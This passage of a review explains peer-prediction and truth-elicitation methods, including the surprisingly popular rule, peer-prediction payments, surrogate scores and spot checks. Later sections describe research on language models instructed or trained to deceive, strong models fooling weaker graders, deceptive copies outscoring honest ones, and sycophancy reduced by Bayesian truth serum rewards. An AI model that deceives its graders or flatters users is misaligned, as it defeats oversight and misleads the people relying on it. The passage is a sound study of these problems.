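The rule can overturn a majority even when an answer's share of the vote is only slightly higher than people predicted. In one game, 42% of the group chose the Seattle Seahawks over the Philadelphia Eagles, but the average prediction was 34%, so the rule selected the Seahawks, who won. In another, 22% of a group of 18 chose the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the average prediction was 20%. The rule selected the Browns, who lost, based on a difference equivalent to less than half a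 vote.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, registered their plans in advance and used knowledge quizzes to identify experts. The numbers of correct predictions, with ties counted as half, were:

| Events and respondents | Majority | Confidence-weighted | SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 116½ | 120 | 111 |
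| 216 football games, top quiz scorers | 127½ | 129 | 130 |
| 110 US election races in 2018, all respondents | 87 | 87½ | 88 |
| 110 US election races, self-rated experts | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| 110 US election races, top quiz scorers | 87½ | 88 | 91 |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 306½ | 304½ | 313 |

The SP rule did best of the three methods in all three groups with tested knowledge, but by small margins. Across those groups, it made 12½ more correct predictions than the majority in 791 events, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. It did worst among the football students as a whole and among the self-rated election experts. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in every comparison. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They also changed their plan for the basketball study when recruiting was difficult.

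The surprisingly popular rule helps less when the majority has no strong bias to correct. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the rule does no better than majority voting in its model of groups of language models.

Another weakness is that the rule records only how people vote, so someone who is 55% sure counts as much as someone who is 95% sure if both expect the same amount of disagreement. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, address this with a version in which respondents give probabilities and predict the average probability that others will give. In the Philadelphia model, the average probability for "yes" is 50% and the average prediction is 57%, so this version also selects "no". In theory, it always gives more weight to people with better evidence, which the original rule does not. It outperformed the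 original on a set of 500 decision problems.

### Correcting numerical estimates

The same idea can correct an average estimate. Suppose a large group estimates the value of a painting worth $130,000. Everyone has read a report that values it at $100,000. Each person also has private evidence, which varies from person to person but averages $130,000. If everyone sensibly gives the report a weight of 60% and their own evidence 40%, the average estimate is $112,000. Adding more people doesn't bring the average closer to the truth, because the report affects every estimate.

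Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose asking each person for an estimate and for a prediction of the others' average estimate. Somebody who estimates $112,000 expects the others' private evidence to average $112,000 too, and expects them to rely on the report just as much. This person therefore predicts 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 112,000 = $104,800. Private evidence affects people's own estimates more than it affects their predictions of others, so the gap of $7,200 shows which way it points. Their simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds the gap to the average estimate:

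corrected estimate = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ) = 2f̄ − ḡ,

where f̄ is the average estimate and ḡ is the average prediction. Here it gives $119,200.

An organiser who knew that private evidence had a weight of 40% could divide the gap by 0.4 and recover the $130,000. In practice the organiser doesn't know this weight, and underestimating it would make the correction too large. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, suggests adding twice the gap, which gives $126,400. He proves that, under Palley and Soll's model, this is the largest fixed multiple that never gives a higher expected squared error than the simple average in a large group, however strong or widespread the private evidence is.

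Rilling compared the methods on twelve datasets, including estimates of calories, grocery prices and the bias of coins. The minimal pivot had a smaller error than the simple average in all twelve. The reduction was 5% for calories and 29% for one set of coins. Doubling the correction gave the best result of any method in eight of them. For both the minimal pivot and the doubled version, two of the twelve improvements over the simple average could have been due to chance. In their own coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the coin was nearly fair, and less when it almost always landed on the same side.

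### Choosing a ranking

An organiser may want to rank several items instead of choosing one answer. In principle, the rule could treat each possible ranking as a separate answer. But Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that respondents would then have to predict the vote share of all m! rankings of m items. Four items have 24 rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million, so a practical method has to ask respondents for less.

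One option is to apply the SP rule to each pair of items. Each respondent ranks the items and predicts, for each pair, what share of the group will put the first item above the second. Suppose people rank three paintings by price:

| Comparison | Actual share | Average prediction | SP result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X above Y | 60% | 75% | Y above X |
| X above Z | 70% | 65% | X above Z |
| Y above Z | 55% | 50% | Y above Z |

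The majority's ranking is X, Y, Z, while the surprisingly popular (SP) results give Y, X, Z. With ten items, each respondent makes only 45 predictions, one for each pair. But the results can form a circle, with X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. The organiser then needs another rule, such as choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest results. The theorem for two answers also no longer guarantees that each result is correct, because the share of people who put X above Y may depend on where Z belongs.

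### Respondents who care which answer wins

The theorem assumes that respondents have no interest in the outcome. A respondent who wants an answer to win can vote for it and predict that hardly anyone else will. In the Philadelphia model, an honest yes voter has a weight of 0.14, because that voter expects 14% of people to disagree. The same voter can raise this weight to 1 by predicting that nobody will vote yes. If slightly more than one in six respondents did this without changing their votes, the average predicted share of yes votes would fall from 81% to below 67%, and the rule would select yes.

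Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying respondents by their Bayesian truth serum scores, which penalise inaccurate predictions. If the two parts of the score have equal weight, a yes voter who predicts 1% instead of 86% loses more than 3 bits on the prediction. This helps only if respondents care more about the payments than the result. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* instead builds on the SP rule to design a voting method for people who have preferences about the outcome.

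## Paying for unique information that cannot be checked

Peer prediction pays for a report based only on how it relates to other agents' reports, so an agent earns nothing for information that no other agent can corroborate, however valuable it is.

No rule based on reports alone can avoid this. If an agent's signal is statistically independent of everyone else's, the agent can invent answers at random, with the same frequencies as its honest ones, and the payer will see the same statistics and pay the same on average. The two coin-tossers' results are independent, so peer scores pay both agents nothing, although their reports together determine X.

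Partly corroborated information earns more, but redundant information earns the most. Under the same mutual-information payments as before, A earns 1 bit per question with B as its peer, while C earns only 0.042 bits with either of them. Only 0.278 bits of A's payment reflect information about X, and the other 0.722 come from the newspaper's errors, which A and B share. C could earn 24 times as much by dropping its own source and reading the newspaper.

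### Paying only for what the payer doesn't already know

A payer that already has A's report can subtract what this report tells it about the peer:

payment to i = log₂ P(peer's report | i's report, A's report) − log₂ P(peer's report | A's report).

The first term is the original peer-prediction score with A's report as extra evidence. The second is the score the payer could have achieved without agent i. On average, the payment equals the conditional mutual information between agent i's report and its peer's, given A's. B earns zero with any peer, because its report adds nothing to A's. C also earns zero if B is its only peer, because the payer could get everything in B's report from A's.

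C therefore needs a peer with independent information. Suppose agent D has its own signal, which is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of everyone else's. The pairs then share this much information, in bits:

| Pair | Without conditioning | Given A's report |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.042 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.019 | 0.0085 |

Conditioning removes the reward for redundancy, but it leaves C with very little reward. C's report is worth about nine times as much, 0.077 bits, when scored against the ground truth, because D is an unreliable substitute for the truth.

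Such a small average payment is hard to distinguish from luck. C receives 0.093 bits when it and D both agree with A (41% of the time) and 0.235 when both disagree with A (17%). It loses 0.166 when only one of them agrees with A (42%). The standard deviation is 0.16 bits, 18 times the average, so C must answer about 1,370 questions before its expected average is two standard errors above zero, compared with about 145 under leave-one-out payments with ground truth. If the payer also has to estimate the probabilities from the reports, two agents that guess at random over 170 questions will appear to share as much information as C and D do.

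The payer can offer more per bit, but this also increases the random variation in C's payment. To cover 10 cents' worth of work by C, the payer must offer about $11.80 per bit, compared with $1.30 if it had ground truth. At the higher rate, C's payment for a single question has a standard deviation of about $1.85.

### Scoring written reviews

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, apply conditioning to text. No payer can list every possible review with its probability, but a language model can estimate how likely one text is, given another. Their basic rule puts agent i's review into a prompt and pays the logarithm of the probability that the model then gives to a peer's review. Under this rule, a reviewer who merely restates a paper's abstract still earns something, because the abstract helps predict what other reviewers write.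 The conditional version therefore adds a synopsis, such as the abstract, to the prompt:

score of i = log P(peer's review | i's review, synopsis).

This leaves out the second term of the earlier formula, which agent i can't influence. Before scoring, a language model rewrites both reviews in a standard format, so that reviewers don't gain from writing in a similar style.

Lu and colleagues tested the rules on reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, before reviewers commonly used language models. In 500 random draws, they replaced a human review with one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and measured how far the score fell:

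| Replacement | Synopsis in the prompt | Average fall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4 | no | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 5.4 | 14.7 |

The two versions use different scales, so to compare their falls we divide each by its standard deviation. For GPT-4, adding the synopsis raises this ratio from 0.14 to 0.36. If the falls follow a bell curve, as they roughly did, the human review outscores its replacement about 56% of the time without the synopsis and 64% with it. A payer could use such scores to compare reviewers over dozens of reviews, but not to judge a single review.

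This test doesn't show how reviewers would respond to the payments, because nobody was paid, or how newer models would score, because the replacement reviews came from models released by 2023. Rewarding unique information also still conflicts with requiring corroboration. If a reviewer finds a fatal error that no other reviewer mentions, the discovery doesn't help predict the peer's review, so it earns nothing extra.

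Lu and colleagues also prove that the payer must scale up the scores as the conditional information shrinks. The scale factor is roughly the cost of careful work divided by the conditional information, and it also multiplies any error in the language model's probabilities. At C's rate of $11.80 per bit, an error of 0.001 bits could make misreporting worth up to 1.2 cents per question.

### Detecting workers who copy a language model

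The easiest signal for online data labelers to get is now often a language model's answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on text-summary tasks. Ordinary peer prediction rewards such workers for agreeing with one another.

To fix this, they have a language model label the questions too, then apply Correlated Agreement separately to each group of questions that received the same label. A worker who copies the model gives the same answer throughout a group and so earns nothing.

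This works perfectly only if the payer's labels capture everything the copiers have in common. Suppose the payer's copy of the newspaper has one answer in ten misprinted at random. Given this copy, A and B still share 0.469 bits, while C and D share only 0.012. The redundant pair, A and B, would earn more than C and D unless fewer than about one answer in 1,400 were misprinted.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in real labels. They asked five language models to judge whether social-media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and which of two chatbot answers was better. Two sets of labels from the same model remained correlated even after the researchers conditioned on a third set. The rule therefore cannot guarantee honesty against every strategy. For example, a worker might form an opinion, look up the model's label and answer yes if either one is yes.

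A weaker condition is enough when workers sometimes do the work and otherwise guess or copy a model's labels. Given the payer's labels, careful human answers must be more closely related to one another than a model's labels are to each other or to human answers. Zhang and colleagues found that this held in their data when the payer used the same model as the copiers, but not reliably when it used a different one. They suggest that a payer who doesn't know which model workers use should calculate the score with each likely model and take the lowest.

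To test detection, they replaced some of the original workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The figures below are the chance that a genuine worker scores higher than a cheat, averaged over many mixtures of cheats, with the tenth percentile in brackets:

| Task | Correlated Agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
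| Hateful comments | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Conditioning helped most with the chatbot answers, where the older rule sometimes ranked cheats above genuine workers. In most cases, it beat the older rule even when the payer had model labels for only half of the questions. The test treats all the original workers as honest, although some may have cheated, and it doesn't show that payments would change anyone's behaviour. Older methods also work well when there are few copiers or each uses a different model.

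The method makes sense only where human judgement is the standard. If the model is more accurate than people, any agreement left among the workers after conditioning may be a shared mistake, which the payer would reward.

### Correcting for a peer's errors

Conditional peer scores pay C too little because D is often wrong. If the payer knows how often D is wrong, it can correct for this. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) uses a peer's answer as a noisy version of the truth and adjusts the score so that the errors cancel on average. For a yes-or-no question and a peer who is wrong with probability e whichever answer is true, the adjusted score is

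[(1 − e) × S(if the peer is right) − e × S(if the peer is wrong)] / (1 − 2e),

where S is any proper score. Suppose A forecasts 80% and the payer uses C's answer, with e = 0.3. Relative to a 50% forecast, A's ordinary logarithmic score would be 0.678 if its favoured answer is true and −1.322 if it is false. The adjusted score is 2.178 if C agrees with A and −2.822 if C disagrees. C agrees 62% of the time, so A expects 0.278 bits, exactly as with ground truth.

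The payer can therefore also calculate leave-one-out payments without ground truth. If it scores the forecasts of A, B and C against D's answers, C's expected payment is the full 0.077 bits. However, this correction doesn't make D more informative. C's payment has a standard deviation of 1.47 bits, so the payer needs about 1,480 questions to distinguish its average from zero, slightly more than under the conditional peer score.

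The payer must also learn the error rate. If three agents make independent errors, the payer can in principle work it out from how often their answers match. A matches C and D 62% of the time each, and C matches D 58% of the time. If all three agents do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 80% for A and 70% each for C and D. But if the payer unknowingly uses B instead of D, the same calculation gives the wrong accuracies. A and B always match, and each matches C 62% of the time, so A and B appear to be right 100% of the time and C only 62%. If the payer then uses A's answers as the truth, B can earn a full bit and C only 0.042 bits. The mutual-information rule gives the same amounts, so the original problem returns when the payer hasn't noticed a shared error.

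*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores for forecasts about scientific claims, on questions that would never be settled. It acknowledges that, without verification, there is little evidence about whether the scores identified the best experts.

### Markets that settle on a later forecast

Another substitute for the truth is the forecast of somebody who has seen more evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use Hanson's market scoring rule with the market's final forecast in place of the answer. If an agent moves the forecast for the answer 1 from p to q, and the market ends at r, the agent receives

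r log₂(q / p) + (1 − r) log₂[(1 − q) / (1 − p)].

Suppose A moves the forecast from 50% to 80%. A receives 0.578 bits if the market ends at 95%, and loses 0.722 bits if it ends at 30%. A doesn't know what later agents will find, but if everyone is honest, A expects the final forecast to equal its own belief on average. The expected payments to A, B and C are therefore the same as if they were scored against the ground truth. If every agent repeats the starting forecast, they all earn zero.

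However, A can sometimes gain by exaggerating, because A's forecast also influences the final one. Suppose the newspaper gives only a weak hint that justifies a forecast of 60%, but A claims 80% and later agents believe it. If only one agent follows, with a signal as good as C's, A expects 0.235 bits from exaggerating and 0.029 from honesty. If nine such agents follow, their evidence outweighs the exaggeration, and A expects only 0.018 bits from it.

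Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last k agents a flat fee and score only the earlier ones. The payer ends the market with a small probability after each report, so nobody knows in advance who will be among the last. If every signal is as good as C's, their theorem guarantees that 45 later agents are enough to keep any agent's expected influence on the final forecast below one percentage point. A payer that also wants about 55 scored agents would set the probability of ending the market to 1%. Each agent then has a 36% chance of receiving the flat fee, whatever it reports.

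The guarantee requires signals that are independent once the truth is fixed. Suppose instead that everyone after C has read only the newspaper. Nobody can contradict C, so the market ends wherever C leaves it. C earns 0.057 bits by claiming that its signal agrees with A's and 0.109 bits by claiming that it disagrees, so it will claim to disagree whatever its signal is. A unique signal therefore still needs corroboration, which in this market must come from later agents.

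Srinivasan and colleagues say experiments are the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the design as closer to sequential peer prediction than to a true market. It also discusses a conventional prediction market about scientific replications, whose organisers paid out on the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so it didn't test the incentives created by paying on final prices.

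### Occasional checks against the truth

The payer can often establish the truth with some effort, for instance by having a teaching assistant regrade an essay. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that a payer who can do this should abandon peer prediction, because a payer who doesn't know how the signals are distributed cannot tell a useful signal from one that takes little effort to obtain. Of any two signals that agents could honestly report under some rule, the useful one may pay less, and then agents do better by reporting the other. If both pay the same, agents prefer the one that takes less effort.

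Gao and colleagues propose instead to check a random sample of answers, reward the correct ones and pay a flat amount for unchecked answers, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. In the earlier example, the reward had to average about 3.3 times the cost of A's work. If the work costs 10 cents, that average is about 33 cents, so a reward of $2 for each correct checked answer requires checking one answer in six, and a reward of $10 requires checking one in thirty. They report that a system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

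Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, adding peer prediction for unchecked answers does not reduce the number of checks needed. Their result covers every rule they knew of that requires no prior knowledge of the signals. If all the agents report a signal that takes little effort to obtain, the peer payments reward each of them for continuing. The payer must then check often enough to draw agents away from this pattern, or to make honest reporting more profitable than the pattern. Either takes at least as many checks as paying a flat amount for unchecked answers.

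One reply is to condition on the low-effort signal. In the earlier example, peer payments for counting letters raised the average reward that A needs from 0.33 to 2. If the payer compares only questions with the same letter-count result, A loses nothing by abandoning the count, and the required reward falls back to 0.33. A payer who doesn't have the low-effort signal can ask agents for it. As Lu and colleagues explain, *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* responds to Gao and colleagues with a rule that asks agents for both the shortcut and the intended answer, then conditions on the shortcut. These replies work only for shortcuts that the payer has thought of, so agents who find another one can still coordinate on it.

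Another reply is to base the peer comparisons on checked answers. Gao and colleagues describe a design by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. The teacher checks the top layer, and each lower layer is scored against the one above. Students in the top layer have a reason to be honest, so those in the second layer do too, and so on down. This makes honesty the only equilibrium, provided students know which layer they are in.

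The case against peer prediction also has limits. Gao and colleagues count checks and ignore the amount paid, which suits grades or virtual points better than money. They also require honesty to be the equilibrium that pays agents the most, even when agents can coordinate perfectly on a signal that takes little effort to get. If agents can't coordinate, peer payments may encourage them to work even without checks.

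Checking accuracy alone would still pay A and B twice for the same newspaper. To pay for unique information, the payer can calculate leave-one-out payments on the checked questions and scale them up. If it checks one question in ten and pays ten times the usual amount, C still expects 0.077 bits per question. The following table compares this with the other ways of paying C:

| How the payer scores C | Average payment (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Questions needed to distinguish the average from zero |
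|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth on every question | 0.077 | 0.46 | 145 |
| Ground truth on one question in ten | 0.077 | 1.48 | 1,490 |
| D's answers, corrected for errors | 0.077 | 1.47 | 1,480 |
| D's answers, conditional peer score | 0.0085 | 0.16 | 1,370 |

One check measures C's contribution about as well as ten of D's answers, so buying checks is better if each costs less than ten answers from D. Checks also don't require D's errors to be independent of everyone else's.

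## Peer scores for evaluating and training language models

Occasional checks require someone who can establish the truth, which is difficult when the agents are language models that know more than the people or programs available to check them. Developers often ask another language model to grade the answers, but a strong model can write false answers that a weaker grader finds convincing. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) replaces the grade with a peer score, so the weaker model only has to predict what another model answered rather than judge whether an answer is right.

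### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

The payer scores the answer of one model, called the source, by how much it helps a second model, the expert, to predict the answer of a third, the target. The steps are:

1. The payer collects the participants' answers to a question, including their reasoning.
2. It shows the expert three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, so that the expert can see how the two relate.
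3. It adds the new question and the source's answer, and reads off the log-probability that the expert gives to the target's exact answer.
4. It repeats the calculation without any of the source's answers, and subtracts the second log-probability from the first.
5. It repeats this for every target and every expert, and adds up the results.

In symbols,

score of s = Σ [log Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pⱼ(Aₜ)],

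where Aₛ and Aₜ are the two answers, Pⱼ is expert j's probability, and the sum runs over the other participants t and the experts j.

In the running example, an expert that knows how A's and C's answers relate expects them to match 62% of the time. C earns log₂ 0.62 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.310 bits if they match and loses 0.396 bits if they don't. On average it earns 0.042 bits, the same as under Kong and Schoenebeck's mutual-information payments. But here the expert supplies the probabilities, so the method also works for free text. Lu and colleagues scored written reviews in much the same way, but without the subtraction. Including the subtraction makes comparisons fairer when some sources' targets are easier to predict than others.

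With only two participants, an expert that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would give both the same score on every question, because A's and C's answers raise each other's probability by the same factor. Any ranking of two participants therefore comes from the expert's imperfect reasoning. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source helps an expert predict a less informed target, but a less informed source doesn't help it predict a well-informed target. That may be true of real language models, but it doesn't follow from their theorems.

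With three or more participants, a perfect expert does produce a ranking, but whoever has the most in common with the others ranks highest. A and B would average 1.042 bits each and C would average 0.084, although only C has information that nobody else has.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that each participant has a personal answer, which it can report honestly or change according to some fixed rule. It also assumes that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of personal answers is. The payer doesn't need to know these beliefs. Everyone reporting honestly is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score.

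The proof combines the arguments behind the original peer-prediction method and Kong and Schoenebeck's mutual-information payments. The theorem also includes the claim that honesty is the equilibrium that pays the experts most, but the proof covers only the participants. An expert would score highest if all the participants always gave the same answer, because it could then predict them perfectly.

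A personal answer can be wrong, and if the participants share a misconception, answering honestly means repeating it. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems don't address collusion.

The second theorem drops the shared beliefs. It assumes instead that the beliefs of participants and experts are independent draws from the same population, with limits on two quantities. I₀ limits how strongly anyone thinks that one participant's answer can be linked to another's, and L₀ limits how far any two agents can disagree about the probability of an answer. (Both are measured as logarithms of ratios.) The payer averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can then gain more than ε by being dishonest when the others are honest, provided that the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

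[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ],

where |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The proof mentions a version with ε² in place of ε, which would require still more. The experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the theorem doesn't explain why they worked.

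### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues deliberately reduced a model's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it with peer scores. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B served as participants, one of them instructed to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects.

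For each question, they paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. They used 120,000 such pairs for direct preference optimization, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair. They used correct answers only to measure the results.

The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than the same training with grades instead of peer scores, even when the grader was Mistral-7B, a model about 50 times larger than the expert. Peer-score training had little effect on an undamaged model, so the experiment shows that it can restore lost accuracy but not that it can raise accuracy above the original level.

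The design also made the task easier in two ways. Three of the four participants were honest, so an answer could score well by resembling the majority. And the ranked pairs were fixed in advance, so the model being trained could not search for answers that would fool the expert, as it could if a payer scored each new answer during training.

### Telling honest models from deceptive ones

A payer can also use peer scores to evaluate models without training them. In a basic test with Mistral-7B as the expert, larger Llama models (up to 405 billion parameters) tended to score higher than smaller ones.

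Qiu and colleagues then compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The scores predicted honesty better as the size gap between participants and expert grew, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. A language model that graded the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size.

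Qiu and colleagues explain this pattern by how much the expert depends on the source. A capable expert can work out the target's answer by itself, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one does more harm.

The pattern also appeared in a group with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, so honest answers had no majority to match. It appeared again with MisleadLM, a model that became deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback rather than because it was instructed to deceive.

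Another test by Qiu and colleagues had less clear results. They ran one honest and one deceptive copy of each of six models and counted how often the honest copy scored higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Expert | Average over the six participant models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 70% | 54–80% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 73% | 67–80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 58–79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 44–70% |
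| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 66–81% |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 53–67% |

An expert with 7 billion parameters had the best average and one with 3 billion had the worst, so a payer can't choose an expert by size alone. The uneven results are less surprising given that a perfect expert would score both copies equally.

### Peer scores and correct answers

An honest model can still be wrong, and peer scores are much less closely linked to correctness than to honesty. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness. The consistency method is a simpler alternative that scores agreement among answers.

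| Size of expert or grader | Peer score | Consistency | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The peer score accounts for at most about 4% of the variation in correctness. When the expert had 7 billion parameters, correct answers scored lower on average than wrong ones, but using a grader of that size gave the best results.

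Qiu and colleagues reply that the correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome is always low, even if the score separates right from wrong perfectly. This explains only a small part of the problem, because the correlation would be 0.80 if half the answers were correct and a score with a bell-shaped distribution separated them perfectly. Their comparison with the 7-billion-parameter grader, which reached only 0.24, is a better defence of the small experts. Neither point explains why the correlation turns negative with larger experts.

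Averaging over all the questions in a subject raises the correlation between peer scores and accuracy to 0.50. The correlation was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Some of the overall correlation may reflect how hard each subject is for every model, so Qiu and colleagues also compared models in pairs. The model with the higher peer score in a subject again tended to be more accurate. They suspect that the scores work better in science because models disagree less about which answers are likely in those subjects.

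To use the method, a payer has to find an expert that works. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. The payer therefore still needs some ground truth, and must assume that an expert that works on those tasks will also work on questions the payer can't check.

### When half the participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but when there were two or three deceivers, they scored higher.

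With the smaller SmolLM-360M, the scores were more resistant to deception. They still favoured honesty with two deceivers and gave mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues also calculated that, with this model, a participant who alone switched from honesty to deception would lower its own score overall, however many of the others were deceptive. A participant would therefore still have a reason to be honest, but a payer who picked the top scorer in a mostly deceptive group might pick a deceiver.

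With a perfect expert, the outcome would depend on which participants have the most in common. In a group of two honest and two deceptive models, the deceptive models win if their answers resemble each other more than the honest models' answers do. This is a risk when copies of one model deceive in the same way.

### The Bayesian truth serum as a reward against sycophancy

A sycophantic model gives the answer that the user seems to want. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) to train models not to do this in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They give a model a true-or-false question together with a user's opinion, and sample 64 responses. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". They treat each response as a separate respondent and give it a BTS score that weights its answer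 and its prediction equally. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the user wrongly believes that a statement is true, and 40 of the 64 responses (62.5%) also answer "true". If every response includes a prediction that 75% will answer "true", that answer is less common than predicted and has an information score of −0.263 bits, while "false" scores 0.585 bits. Training then moves the model away from the user's view. But if every prediction is 50%, "true" scores 0.322 bits and "false" scores −0.415 bits, so training makes the model more sycophantic.

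Mytsyk and colleagues therefore rely on the prediction score to improve the predictions first. Consistent with this account, sycophancy rose temporarily early on in four of their five BTS runs with different weights, but they ran each version only once.

They prove that honest predictions are optimal and that, in a large enough group, an honest answer gets a higher average reward than a sycophantic one, even if some of the other responses are sycophantic. They also prove that coordinating the responses in advance can't raise their information scores above those for honesty, although reversing every answer would score just as well. These proofs compare average rewards, so they don't establish that training will make the model less sycophantic.

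The proofs treat each response as a rational respondent whose private signal is a random draw from the model's underlying belief about the answer. They also assume that all the responses share a prior about that belief, and that each follows the user with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on its signal. A shared prior is easier to accept here than among people, because one model produces every response from the same prompt.

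It is less clear that one response's answer is evidence about the others. If the model could calculate exactly how often it answers "true", one answer would add no information about the rest, as with tosses of a coin whose bias is known, and BTS would give no incentive for honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that the model can't calculate this frequency within a single response, so its answer there remains useful evidence.

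Under these assumptions, the reward favours what the model believes, whether or not it is true. Mytsyk and colleagues accept that the reward would preserve a false belief. Because 64 responses from one model all come from the same source, they can reveal what the model already knows but can't supply the kind of independent information that C adds to A's.

### What happened in training

In the main test, Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 questions. They tested it on 100 others, asking each with and without the user's opinion. The share of answers that changed between the two versions fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user gave an opinion and fell by two percentage points when the user didn't.

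They also trained the model with parts of the BTS score, with other peer-prediction rules and with correct answers. One alternative, the Peer Truth Serum, asks for no prediction. It pays a response that matches a peer's, and pays more if the model has rarely given that answer to the question before. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Reward | Answers that change, plain prompt | Answers that change, BTS prompt | Accuracy with the user's opinion, plain prompt |
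|---|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19.0 | −18.5 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −24.0 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | −20.9 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18.0 | −21.9 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | −24.0 | +14 |
| Robust BTS | +11.3 | +0.5 | −13 |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | +0.2 | −3.6 | −5 |

With the information score alone, the model collapsed onto a single answer. Because it never changed that answer, the apparent improvement under the BTS prompt is not a sign of honesty. The collapse matches the theory, in which the prediction score is needed to keep the predictions accurate.

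The robust version of BTS failed, although it has the stronger guarantee in small groups. It rewards a response for agreeing with a peer, so it doesn't penalize responses that drift together towards the user's view. The full BTS score and the Peer Truth Serum both give rarer answers a larger reward, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this extra reward reduces sycophancy. Another possible explanation they give is that robust BTS scores are noisier, because each depends on only two other responses.

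The result for the prediction score alone is harder to explain with either account. This score doesn't depend on the model's answer, so in theory it gives the model no reason to change that answer, yet it reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full score. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that the BTS prompt tells the model it will earn a reward for an answer more common than expected. This wording may have influenced the answers even when the actual reward didn't.

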